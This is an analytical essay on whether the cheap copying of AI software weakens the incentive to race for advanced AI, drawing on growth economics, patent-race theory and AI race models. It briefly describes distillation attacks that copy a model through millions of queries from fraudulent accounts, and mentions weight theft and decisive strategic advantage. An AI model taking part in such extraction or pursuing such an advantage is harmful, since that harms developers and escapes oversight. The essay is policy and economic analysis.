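# Does the cheap copying of software weaken the incentive to race for advanced AI?

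## The argument and the terms it uses

Politicians and company executives often describe the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a race, above all between the United States and China. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", opens with the prediction that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will reap broad economic and military benefits. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote senators and lobbyists who argue against domestic regulation by saying that if America slows down, China will get ahead.

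Some writers argue that winning the race for advanced AI is worth much less than it seems, because AI is software. A program costs almost nothing to copy, and one person's use of it does not use it up. They expect whoever comes second to soon have what the leader has, without paying for the expensive first version. A country or company that hurries would therefore take on cost and danger for an advantage it would soon lose.

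In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They say an actor races to AGI if the goal of reaching it before others is the main driver of its decisions about AI. They ask whether racing serves the actor's own interest, which is a narrower question than whether it would be good for the world.

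An incentive to race is a self-interested reason to develop AI faster than one would if no rival existed. AI companies may hurry even when speed is not the best choice for their own interests. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, gives the analogy of chess champions playing hard against one another in a place where all the prizes are for checkers.

### The argument, step by step

Written out, the argument has five steps:

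1. Advanced AI is software.
2. Software is non-rival (any number of people can use it at once) and cheap to copy.
3. So rivals soon get what the leader has.
4. So being first gains an actor little.
5. So racing is not in an actor's self-interest.

The argument has a gap between its second and third lines. Anyone who holds a file can duplicate it for next to nothing, but that doesn't determine who gets to hold the file. The third line, "rivals soon get what the leader has", follows only if the leader cannot keep rivals out for long. Economists call the ability to keep others out excludability and treat it as a separate property of a good.

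The later steps also need added assumptions. A short lead is worth little only if its holder can't use it to achieve anything lasting. Even a small gain is a reason to race unless racing costs more than it brings in.

### Rival, non-rival and excludable

The terms "rival", "non-rival" and "excludable" come from public finance, and the economist Paul Romer made them central to the theory of economic growth. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) defines a good as rival if one party's use of it prevents another's, and as non-rival if one party's use in no way limits anyone else's. A chip is rival because nobody else can use it while one company is training a model on it. A recipe is non-rival because any number of cooks can follow it at once. The paper calls a good excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it. A file on a well-guarded server is excludable but also non-rival,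 since a thousand people could use it at once if the owner let them in.

Romer's founding text on non-rival goods gives the code of a computer program as an example of a good that is excludable, meaning that its owner can withhold it from others, through laws against copying or through encryption. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2018), which awarded Romer a Nobel prize, published a chart that lists computer software, a secret soft-drink recipe and the Pythagorean theorem as non-rival goods, and grades goods from 0 to 100 percent by how far someone can control them. Non-rival goods differ in this respect, since a drinks company can keep its recipe secret but nobody can withhold the theorem.

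Where a good falls on that scale depends partly on effort. Bet On It's *The Continua of Excludability and Rivalry* points out that a little security keeps some non-payers away from a program and more spending keeps out more of them. Almost nothing is completely excludable or completely open. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, qualifies the whole theory in a similar way. Everyone could use an idea once somebody has had it, but patents may restrict its use, and people sometimes forget ideas altogether, as happened with Roman concrete.

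A non-rival good can also be hard to copy. *Embedded Ideas and Economic Growth* (2015) uses Roger Federer's tennis as an example. After years of gruelling practice, Novak Djokovic and Rafael Nadal had copied enough of it to beat him sometimes, and Federer was no less skilled afterwards. Romer would class such skills as rival, because a skill is tied to a body that can be in only one place at a time, but the copying takes years under either label. AI involves both files that can be copied in minutes and engineers' know-how, which cannot.

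Romer also shows what cheap copying leaves untouched. Suppose a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design of a hard disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and turns out 100,000 drives a year. To double its output it needs a second factory and another 100 workers. It does not need another 10,000 hours of design. In symbols, with *A* for the non-rival inputs, *X* for the rival ones and *λ* for any multiple,

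*F*(*A*, *λX*) = *λF*(*A*, *X*).

A company can reuse a design for free, but its second factory costs as much as its first. If AI works the same way, a rival who copies a model still has to get the chips and electricity to run it.

In the same example, if competition pushed the price of the drives down to the cost of manufacturing them, the firm that designed them first would never recover what it spent on the design. Romer concludes that private firms pay for research only because they can keep at least part of the benefit. Companies are now spending very large sums on AI research, so presumably they expect to keep some of the benefit too.

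### What a rival can copy

"Copying AI" can mean copying the weights, the behaviour or the ideas, and they leave a company by different routes.

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers publish their weights, and their models are called open-weight models. Others guard their weights, so a rival would have to steal them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this protection would stop a determined state. They report that observers generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states, and they think no quick fix will get a company to level four or five. They add that the thief must also be skilled enough to use the stolen model and improve it.

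In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls why he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open. They assumed that AI would take the form of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could be their own frontier laboratory. Instead, he writes, people who download open weights can use the model but cannot improve it. A rival that copies a model therefore gains its current capabilities but must develop any further advances itself.

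A model's behaviour can be copied through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs so that the second model acquires some of the same abilities. This can be done by sending the original model a great many questions, without breaking into any system. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Three US security agencies later described such campaigns as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, in an advisory reported by CyberScoop. It is less clear how good the copies are. The presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in a White House memo that distillation lets foreign actors release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost,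 according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The word "appear" allows for the possibility that a copy does well on the usual tests but worse on other tasks.

Distillation, unlike theft, also requires a model that the imitator can query. Whitfill, in *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes*, suggests that a fast follower, an actor that lets others pay for the first version, could use a leader's newest release to train the next generation without paying for the steps in between. A commenter on the post expects leaders to keep their best models for internal use and release weaker ones. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal model of competing AI firms, includes this gap between private and public capability. In the model, a longer delay before release lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

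Ideas also spread, including training methods, designs, and the knowledge that some approach works. They spread through staff who change jobs, published papers, espionage, and talk at parties, as one contributor to the discussion in *Thoughts on AI 2027* remarks, adding that non-disclosure agreements "only work so well". Ideas are the hardest of these things to keep secret, but they are also the furthest from a working product, because the recipient still has to train a model.

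The copying lag is the time between one actor reaching a capability and a rival gaining an equivalent one. It can differ for weights, behaviour and ideas, even when all three are copied from the same company.

### Arbel and Tokson's case

Arbel and Tokson give the fullest current version of the argument. They claim that AI competition has no finish line, that AI knowledge is leaky, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would let an early seller hold on to a market.

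Most of their evidence concerns leakage. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to take the lead. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's open Llama, and Meta reportedly set up war rooms to work out how DeepSeek had done so well. Their main example is o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, released in September 2024. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods, but the release showed everyone that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a rival model within months. They infer that a leader who speeds up may cause its competitors to speed up too.

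The o1 episode is good evidence that ideas leak. It is weaker evidence about the cheap copying of software because, by Arbel and Tokson's account, OpenAI revealed a goal that was known to be achievable, and DeepSeek still had to build a model that achieved it. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography (the process that prints the most advanced chips), which they attribute to industrial capacity, huge capital investment and unwritten manufacturing skill. They think AI spreads through papers, public interfaces and hired researchers, though one could object that AI depends on the chips this lithography prints.

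Arbel and Tokson argue that customers increasingly treat models as interchangeable and switch between them based on price and convenience. They draw on Goldstein and Salib (2026), whose *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* disputes the view that high training costs and a growing stock of user data will let one company dominate the market. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge strong arguments on both sides.

They consider one route to a durable lead, recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. But they doubt it would secure such a lead, arguing that returns usually diminish, that hardware and electricity will eventually set the pace, and that followers will catch up once their own systems start improving themselves. They accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could bring enormous strategic advantages, but say that deploying it before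 anyone knows how to align it with human goals would be extraordinarily reckless. This may well be right, but the argument relies on the danger of racing rather than on cheap copying.

The rest of Arbel and Tokson's argument is about the harms of racing. A state that fears a rival's superweapon might strike first. Officials who treat AI as a race may create one, because each side sees the other's investment as a threat. Commanders under time pressure give machines too much control. Arbel and Tokson still think an American lead is worth having, as it would be in any other competitive industry, and they want governments to weigh it against its drawbacks in the usual way.

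### Alexander's analogy, and his exception

Alexander made a shorter version of the case in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, before GPT-5 existed. He writes that Thomas Edison may have won the electricity race, since he got rich, but the balance of power did not change and every developed country now has electricity. He says much the same of cars and computers. He treats nuclear weapons as different because a country either has them or does not. By contrast, when the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies just had slightly worse planes. He compares AI to the bombers, because a country two years behind has somewhat worse AI and can "just steal the tech and catch up".

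He makes an exception for a sudden takeoff, in which AI that improves itself crosses some threshold and becomes far more capable overnight. Whoever reached the threshold second would have lost. When he wrote the essay, he was sceptical of a sudden takeoff because computing power so often limits progress. He later set out a reply to that doubt in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. The reply is that smarter researchers, human or artificial, get more out of the same computing power, and that better methods had produced about half of the gains since 2020.

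Eric Drexler reaches a related conclusion by a different argument. In AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he expects the prospect of abundance to shift strategic incentives, regardless of who copies whose software.

### Finish lines, firms and states

A race in the strict sense has a finish line, a point at which somebody has won. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that "there is no GDP race", though countries compare their growth. For AI, the only finish line they find plausible is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) assumes a finish line by modelling AI as a winner-takes-all research contest. In a continuing competition, a follower who gets a copy six months late loses six months of benefits, but if there is a finish line, the copy may arrive after the contest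 is over.

The incentive also depends on who is racing. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race* considers a single company selling a closed model against a free open one. Let *f*(*x*) be the daily value to a customer of a model that cost *x* to train. If the open model cost *x* and the company's cost a larger amount *y*, a customer will pay at most *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*) a day for the company's model, so a better open model reduces its revenue. But the extra revenue from upgrading to a model that costs even more, *z*, is proportional to *f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*), which doesn't depend on *x*. An open model that trails the company's current one therefore doesn't discourage the upgrade. Expecting the open model to soon surpass the current one does discourage it, because the upgrade will then earn less.

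States, unlike firms, do not depend on sales revenue. A commenter on the same post suggests that a government that had given up on catching up might start spending heavily once an open model brought its researchers close to the frontier. Cheap copying could then weaken the incentive for firms while strengthening it for governments. Alexander's later Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* describes a similar scenario, in which China steals the leading American weights and keeps near parity, and an arms race still follows.

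### The gain from being first

The argument depends on the gain from being first, which is the value to an actor of finishing first minus the value to the same actor of finishing second. Copying can change both values. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that if a state prevents copying by securing its weights against theft, winning becomes worth more to it and losing becomes worse for its rivals, so every side has a stronger incentive to race.

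Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lay out the pro-racing view, which they reject, as a table of payoffs. If both sides hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They stress that only the order of the numbers matters. On these payoffs, racing is better whatever the other side does. If the side that held back can copy the racer's work, the 4 may fall and the 0 may rise. If the 4 falls below 3 and the 0 rises above 2, holding back becomes better whatever the other side does. If the 0 rises only to 1 and the 4 stays above 3, racing is still better, however little the copying costs. Evidence about copying should therefore be judged by what it shows about how far copying changes these two payoffs, and how much of the gain from being first remains.

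## Economic theory: when cheap imitation leads to waiting

Since at least the 1960s, economists have studied how copying affects the reward for inventing, mostly with drugs, machines and factory processes in mind. They usually worry that imitators will leave inventors too little reason to invent, so that progress comes too slowly. People who fear an AI race worry that it will come too fast. The mechanism is the same in both cases, and the theory gives rough conditions under which copying makes firms wait or hurry.

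### What an inventor needs to keep

Romer starts from three premises: better technology drives economic growth, people develop it largely because they expect the market to reward them, and technology is non-rival, meaning that one firm's use of it doesn't prevent another's. He concludes that firms pay for research only if they can keep part of the benefit, so the ideas behind growth must also be at least partly excludable, meaning that their owners can limit who uses them.

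In his disk-drive example, a second factory needs no second design. Suppose the firm also doubles its design time from 10,000 hours to 20,000 and gets a 30-megabyte drive instead of a 20-megabyte one. With two factories and 200 workers, twice as many as before, it now produces 6 trillion megabytes of storage a year, up from 2 trillion, so doubling every input has tripled output.

Such a firm needs some market power to recover the cost of the design, but that power need not make it rich. In Romer's model, anyone can design new goods, and firms keep entering until their earnings above production cost just cover the cost of the design. If AI works like this, a large prize for being first could attract so much spending that the competitors as a group gain nothing from it.

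### Why inventors capture too little

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Arrow explained why inventors keep only part of what their inventions are worth. Without legal protection, an inventor who sells information creates a competitor with the first sale, because the buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost. Keeping the information inside the firm only partly helps, because using it in production reveals some of it and employees take more with them when they change jobs. Selling it is also difficult because buyers can't judge what the information is worth until they see it, and by then they don't need to pay for it.

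Arrow doubted that patents could fix this. Suppose elaborate tests show that a metal resists heat. Under a complete system of property rights, everyone who used the metal for its heat resistance would have to pay. So would another inventor who heard the news and tested chemically related metals, and anyone who benefited from what that inventor found. No real patent law attempts this. Similarly, after OpenAI released o1, it had no way to charge competitors for knowing that reasoning models worked.

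He concluded that private firms will invest too little in research, especially basic research, whose results are mostly used in other people's inventions. One reason is that firms can't capture the full value of what they discover. He also argued that research is risky and that charging for information excludes users who could be served at no cost.

Arrow also compared the incentives of a monopolist and an outsider when copying is not a factor. Let *P* be the monopolist's profit before a major invention and *P′* the profit after it. The monopolist gains only *P′* − *P*, because the invention replaces profits it already had, while an outside inventor selling to a competitive industry gains all of *P′*. If a company earns 6 a year from its current model and would earn 10 from the next one, the next model is worth 4 a year to it and 10 to a newcomer. This suggests that a leader with secure profits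 has less reason to hurry than a challenger does. However, Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent in its industry, whereas the leading AI companies have rivals that can also invent.

### Who gets the profit instead

Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, argued that when imitation is easy, the profits from an invention may go to the owners of complementary assets rather than to the inventor. These assets are the other things needed to make money from the invention, such as factories, distribution networks and repair services.

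Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, begins with the CAT scanner. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, developed it from his research on pattern recognition, and Teece calls it the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973, lost the market lead within six years, and had left the business to later entrants by the eighth. By contrast, IBM succeeded with its 1981 personal computer, even though neither the design nor the components were advanced for their time. IBM had shipped more than 500,000 by the end of 1984.

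Teece calls protection "tight" when a technology is easy to protect and "loose" when protecting it is almost impossible. His example of tight protection is the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, and his example of loose protection is the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for solving planning problems. In AI, weights on a secure server resemble the syrup formula, while a training method, once published, resembles the algorithm. An inventor with tight protection has time to build or buy the complementary assets it lacks, but when protection is loose, whoever already owns those assets has the advantage.

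Assets give this advantage mainly when they are specialised, because rivals can't easily get them. Makers of running shoes mostly use general-purpose equipment that a competitor can also buy. In AI, the obvious candidate for a specialised asset is the chips that every copy of a model has to run on.

Being early can also be a handicap. In a young industry, firms offer very different designs, and an imitator who modifies the original may produce the version that becomes standard. The British manufacturer de Havilland's Comet jet began carrying airline passengers in 1952, six years before Boeing's 707. The Comet had technical and commercial flaws, and de Havilland committed itself to them by going into production. De Havilland lost the market to Boeing, and Douglas took second place.

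The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), where he asked what incentive to do research would remain if AI developers had to publish everything. One incentive comes from owning complementary assets. For example, a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore can profit from its own deposits even if every competitor copies the technique. The originator also has a brief monopoly, because copying an idea and putting it to use takes time. During that time, it might make money just by knowing before anyone else that a market-moving technology has become feasible.

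Bostrom also mentions absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use what others have discovered. Firms do original research partly to maintain this ability. This makes waiting less attractive than it looks, because a company that closes its research department to save money may later have nobody who knows how to copy others' discoveries.

### Races and waiting games

In the 1980s, economists began to treat a firm's choice between trying to invent first and letting a rival do it as a game of timing. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes a race as occurring when the first inventor earns a substantial premium, so that a small difference in the date of discovery makes a large difference to what each competitor gets. Dasgupta (1988), in *Patents, Priority and Imitation or, the Economics of Races and Waiting Games*, considered the effect of imitation and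 paired the race with its opposite, the waiting game.

If the firm that moves first ends up better off than the one that moves second, each firm tries to move just before the other, which economists call preemption. In *Blocking entry in a timing game*, as in earlier work, preemption means that a firm enters sooner than it would have alone, which is close to what people mean by racing for AI. If the second firm ends up better off, each firm waits, hoping the other will go first. Economists call this a waiting game, or a war of attrition.

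Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, analysed two firms in an industry where one firm's innovation spreads to the other. They found that the usual results about research races need not hold when the firm that did not innovate also benefits. Industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but they develop major ones only if imitation is difficult. Advanced AI is surely a major innovation, so this result supports the view that easy copying discourages racing.

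Katz and Shapiro's model rests on a strong assumption. As Femminis and Martini (2007) point out in *Spillovers, disclosure lags, and incentives to innovate*, it lets the follower adopt the new technology at no cost as soon as the leader has invested in it, so the follower can do better than the leader. Femminis and Martini describe Dasgupta's approach as similar. In their own model, copying takes time and reduces the follower's costs without eliminating them.

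Their model has two firms selling the same product, and the innovation lowers the cost of making it. Let *A* be the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the original unit cost, let *x* be the saving per unit, and let *b* measure how quickly the price falls as the firms sell more. Each firm's profit depends on who has innovated:

- neither firm: *A*²/9*b* each
- one firm: (*A* + 2*x*)²/9*b* for the innovator and (*A* − *x*)²/9*b* for the other
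- both firms: (*A* + *x*)²/9*b* each

With *A* = 10, *x* = 2 and *b* = 1, each firm starts with a profit of 11.1. If only one firm innovates, its profit rises to 21.8 and its rival's falls to 7.1. Once both have innovated, each earns 16. The leader therefore earns 14.7 more than its rival, but only until the rival also innovates.

Research also gets cheaper over time in the model, which leads to three possible outcomes. In the first, the follower waits a long time for costs to fall. This gives the leader an advantage so long and valuable that each firm tries to invest first, and the first investment comes very early. In the second, the rival would respond at once to any investment, so neither firm can gain a lead, and both wait and innovate at the same time. In the third, the follower copies as soon as it has learned enough to do so, which shortens the leader's advantage and weakens the pressure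 to be first. Femminis and Martini find that this middle outcome, in which copying slows the race but doesn't end it, prevails over a wide range of conditions.

*Strategic R&D with Knowledge Spillovers and Endogenous Time to Complete* (Lukach, Kort and Plasmans, 2007) models firms that choose how long to spend on a research project. When one firm finishes, the other receives a fraction *β* of the knowledge it needs and has to work out only the rest. A larger *β* makes preemption less likely and attrition, in which each firm waits for the other to finish first, more likely.

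Both outcomes require the two firms to be about equally good at research. If one is much more efficient, it almost always takes the lead, and each firm weighs the benefit of innovating earlier against the cost of working faster. An AI developer far ahead of everyone else might therefore have little reason to race or to wait. In a close contest, either firm could preempt the other, which leaves the winner worse off than if the firms had settled beforehand who would go first.

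### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the time needed to copy interacts with any advantage that remains after copying. The figures are invented, and money is worth the same in every year.

Suppose an AI system will be useful for 20 years. Whoever has it exclusively earns 10 a year from it. A rival copies it after *L* years, and from then on the original developer earns *d* a year more than the rival, perhaps because it has better data centres or more loyal customers. The gain from being first, before costs, is

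10*L* + *d*(20 − *L*).

Inventing the system costs 30 and copying it costs 5, so waiting for somebody else to invent it saves 25. If somebody else is certain to invent it, trying to be first is worthwhile only when the gain from being first is greater than 25.

With a copying lag of five years and no lasting edge, the gain is 50, so racing is worthwhile. If the lag is only four months, the gain falls to 3.3 and waiting is better. People who say cheap copying makes racing pointless have this case in mind. Adding a lasting edge of 1.2 a year to the four-month lag raises the gain to about 27, which makes racing worthwhile again even though the rival has a copy after the first four months.

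| Copying lag | Gain from the lag alone | Yearly edge needed for racing to pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.25 |
| 4 months | 3.3 | 1.10 |
| 1 year | 10 | 0.79 |
| 2 years | 20 | 0.28 |
| 2½ years | 25 | 0 |

In this example, if the leader can keep an edge of 1.25, an eighth of what exclusive possession yields, the incentive to race remains even when copying is instant.

The first developer's edge after its rivals catch up can also be negative. EMI led in scanners, but its competitors did better once they caught up. If a developer gains 60 from six years to itself and then earns 3 a year less than its rival for the remaining fourteen, its total gain from being first is 60 − 42 = 18. Waiting would have been better despite the long lead.

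The price of copying matters less than its speed. If copying were free, waiting would save 30, the value of six months' exclusive possession, instead of 25. Expensive copying would make more difference. Suppose a follower must spend 15 on its own research to maintain its absorptive capacity. Copying then costs 20 in total and waiting saves only 10, so with a four-month lag, an edge of 0.34 a year is enough to make racing worthwhile.

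Discounting future profits would strengthen the case for waiting where the gain is mostly a small advantage spread over many years, because the developer pays for the invention at the start.

### If everyone waits

The calculation assumes that somebody else will invent the system. If both sides wait, neither has anything to copy.

What happens next depends on how much each side earns after copying, which the gain from being first doesn't include. In the case with a four-month lag and no lasting edge, if each side earns 3 a year once both have the system, the inventor ends up with 32.3 after costs and the copier with 54. Each side would prefer to copy, but would rather invent the system than go without it. Both may therefore wait for some time, but eventually one of them will probably invent it.

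Now suppose fiercer competition cuts each firm's earnings to only 1 a year. The copier still makes 14.7, but the inventor loses 7, so no self-interested firm will go first, even though the two firms together would be 7.7 better off if one did. Arrow's answer was for governments, or other bodies that don't need to make a profit, to pay for research. He noted that universities, governments and private individuals had always carried out most basic research.

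Patents are the more familiar remedy for waiting. Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar study firms that can copy one another's successful experiments, and find that patents encourage experimentation and reduce delays. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel assume policy can adjust the cost of imitation, and ask how high it should be when firms may either rush to innovate or wait to imitate. For most inventions, the economists want to avoid long delays. Someone who thinks hurrying advanced AI is dangerous might welcome those delays, and so have a reason to leave copying cheap.

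Paying for an invention also doesn't guarantee finishing first. Suppose two equally capable firms both spend 30, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser gets the system after the usual lag. Racing against a rival who is also racing then yields only half the gain on average, so the gain has to exceed 50 before racing beats waiting. In the example with an edge of 1.2, where the gain is about 27, one firm will now invent and the other will copy, because a second racer would be wasting its money. In the example with the five-year lag, the gain is exactly 50, so racing and waiting are equally good.

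Slivko and Theilen (2011), in *Innovation or Imitation*, find the same range of possibilities in a model where each firm chooses between research and imitation. All the firms may innovate, some may innovate while others imitate, or none may innovate. Cheap copying could thus reduce the number of serious competitors without removing the last one's incentive to innovate.

### Would protecting the weights encourage racing?

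The formula supports the argument that better security for model weights would increase the incentive to race by lengthening the copying lag. If there is no lasting edge, raising the lag from four months to three years increases the gain from 3.3 to 30, which is enough to make racing better than waiting. If the edge is 1.2 a year, the gain rises from about 27 to about 50, but a developer facing a less capable rival would have raced even with the four-month lag.

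One country's security also affects the other's incentives. Suppose country A protects its weights and country B does not protect its own, and each will earn 3 a year once both have the system. For each year A adds to the copying lag, A gains 7 if it finishes first, because it earns 10 that year instead of 3, and B loses 3 if it finishes second. A's incentive to be first therefore rises by 7 and B's by 3, so most of the extra incentive goes to the country that improved its security.

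The size of the effect depends on how else rivals can copy the model. Securing the weights does not stop distillation or the hiring of people who know how the model works. Suppose a rival could steal the weights in two months but would need eight to build an equivalent model by distillation. Perfect security for the weights would then add only six months to the lag and raise the gain from 1.7 to 6.7, which is still far too little to justify racing. Security would have the large effect only if it also protected against the slower methods, or if those methods produced much worse copies.

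If a rival is too far behind to win, stronger protection could also make it give up, as Lukach and colleagues' result on unequal firms suggests, and the leader could then proceed at its own pace. Between close competitors, better security seems more likely to make both hurry. That drawback has to be weighed against benefits such as keeping dangerous models away from criminals.

### Does abundance make the prize less important?

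So far, each unit of income has counted the same however much one already has. Eric Drexler questions this in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, where he argues that if AI enormously increases the world's resources, there will be less reason to fight over the shares. He imagines two parties dividing a fixed total. Increasing that total by 50 percent lets both gain, but each still has a strong incentive to grab most of it. After a 1,000-fold increase, he writes, the difference between getting 50 percent and 90 percent looks relatively small to someone deciding beforehand.

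Drexler uses a logarithmic measure of value, under which doubling one's wealth is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. His result does not follow from this measure. Moving from a 50 percent share of the total to a 90 percent share adds ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, to an actor's utility whether the total is 1 or 1,000, because the total cancels out.

Drexler acknowledges the problem in a footnote. He compares a person who could go from $100,000 a year to $200,000 with one who could receive either $100 million or $200 million. Both differences have the same value on a logarithmic scale, but he says most people would care far more about doubling what they have now than about doubling an enormous windfall. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the chooser's starting position.

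That is plausible as psychology, but it amounts to replacing the logarithm with a function that levels off faster. One common alternative sets utility equal to −1/*Q*, where *Q* is the amount of resources. The gain in utility from taking 90 percent instead of 50 percent then falls from 0.89 to 0.00089 when the total rises from 1 to 1,000. Drexler's conclusion follows easily if people have preferences like this, or if they can have enough of most things. It's less clear that companies or governments have such preferences.

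Even with the logarithm, growth does change how much risk is worth taking. Suppose each party has 0.5 to begin with. It can accept half of the enlarged total for certain, or try to take 90 percent and fall back to 0.5 if it fails. If the total grows by a factor of *G*, trying makes sense only when the chance of failure is below

0.59 / (ln *G* + 0.59).

The limit is about 59 percent for a 50 percent increase, 20 percent for a tenfold increase, and about 8 percent for a 1,000-fold increase. These limits would be lower still if failure left an actor worse off than at the start. A party with a lot to gain from a fair division should therefore be much more careful about risking it. Drexler similarly says that attempts at large unilateral gains could provoke opposition and conflict, and that the losses could include global destruction.

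The calculation assumes that a party that holds back can count on its fair share. If it will instead end up with 10 percent because its rival takes the other 90, then with the 1,000-fold increase it should try to grab the larger share whenever its chance of failure is below about 29 percent, rather than 8 percent. Falling from half to a tenth lowers utility by 1.61, nearly three times what rising from half to nine tenths adds. Fear of the other side is therefore a stronger motive than greed, and abundance does not reduce that difference.

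Drexler makes exceptions for some goods. He accepts that people who value relative status will still care about shares, although he expects high living standards for everyone to soften this. He writes that power over others "remains problematic". He also believes that a country could be secure even if its rivals had far more resources, but he defers the argument and says the subject needs more research. These exceptions are large for states, because governments that describe AI as a race usually talk about power and security.

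### The sizes of *L* and *d*

Theory can show how the copying lag and the lasting edge combine, but their sizes have to be measured. Older research on ordinary industries gives some idea of the lag. Femminis and Martini cite estimates that rivals take on average about 2 years in Japan and 3.4 years in the United States to adopt an unpatented process. In the worked example, with no lasting edge, racing would be justified at the American lag but not at the Japanese one. Leading AI models may be much quicker to copy.

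The edge is harder to measure than the copying lag because it has many possible sources, including chips, customers, skilled staff and a head start on the next model. It also matters more. In the example, misjudging *d* by 1, a tenth of the yearly value of exclusive possession, changes the estimated gain from being first by almost 20, about as much as a two-year error in the copying lag.

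## Game models of AI races, and a laboratory test

In most economic models of invention, the worst that can happen to a firm is that it loses money. In most models of AI races, a developer can finish sooner by taking less care, at the risk of causing a disaster that harms its rivals as well as itself. In these models, a stronger incentive to race leads to less care, more speed, or both.

Copying has two opposite effects on the incentive to race. It makes winning less valuable, because the runner-up soon has much of what the winner has. It also narrows the gap between the rivals, so a leader who slows down is more likely to lose the lead.

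Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) write in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies are less likely to cut corners on safety if being first is worth little. But they also think AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. In that case, companies would still have a reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them was small.

### How sharing brings rivals closer

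In his 2016 paper on openness, Bostrom also expected developers to be closer together in the final stages of a race to superintelligence if they published their code and ideas as they went along. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can work near the frontier.

Bostrom worried mainly that a close race would leave a careful leader too little time for safety work. Suppose a method of controlling an AI takes six months to design, install and test, and the work can't begin until the rest of the system is running. A developer with a two-year lead could stop and do it, but one with a two-month lead would be giving up first place, and perhaps any influence over what happened next, to somebody less careful. Safety measures that make a system worse raise the same problem. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe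 one, only a developer with a big lead can use it without falling behind. Bostrom adds that the more competitors there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

Sharing algorithms also affects who is likely to win, because computing power matters more once everyone has the same software. Bostrom expects this to favour those who are already rich and powerful, since they can buy computers more reliably than breakthroughs.

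However, he gives a reason why sharing could favour small groups. Suppose building an AI takes three key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding each one within some period. A team of ten has about a 65 percent chance of finding each. If everyone works in secret and must find all three ideas, the team is about 276 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If two of the ideas are public, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed. Sharing therefore helps the owners of large data centres if the bottleneck is hardware, and small groups if the bottleneck is one last idea.

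Bostrom recognised that openness also reduces the prize for winning, because it makes a single developer less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Comparing this effect with that of a closer race requires a model that includes both.

### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

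A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's level of safety has a simple formula. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success and also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The leader is secure when the second team gains nothing by overtaking, so it can choose a safety level of up to

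*s* = Δ/*e*,

or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*.

The formula has no term for copying, but copying would affect both of its parts. Sharing algorithms reduces the gap, Δ. Giving the loser a working copy reduces enmity, *e*, because losing is no longer so bad. Copying makes the race safer only when it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the gap. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.8. Its AI then works with probability 25 percent. If copying halves both numbers, the probability stays at 25 percent. If copying cuts the gap to 0.05 but enmity only to 0.6, the probability falls to about 8 percent. If it cuts both to 0.1, the probability rises to 100 percent.

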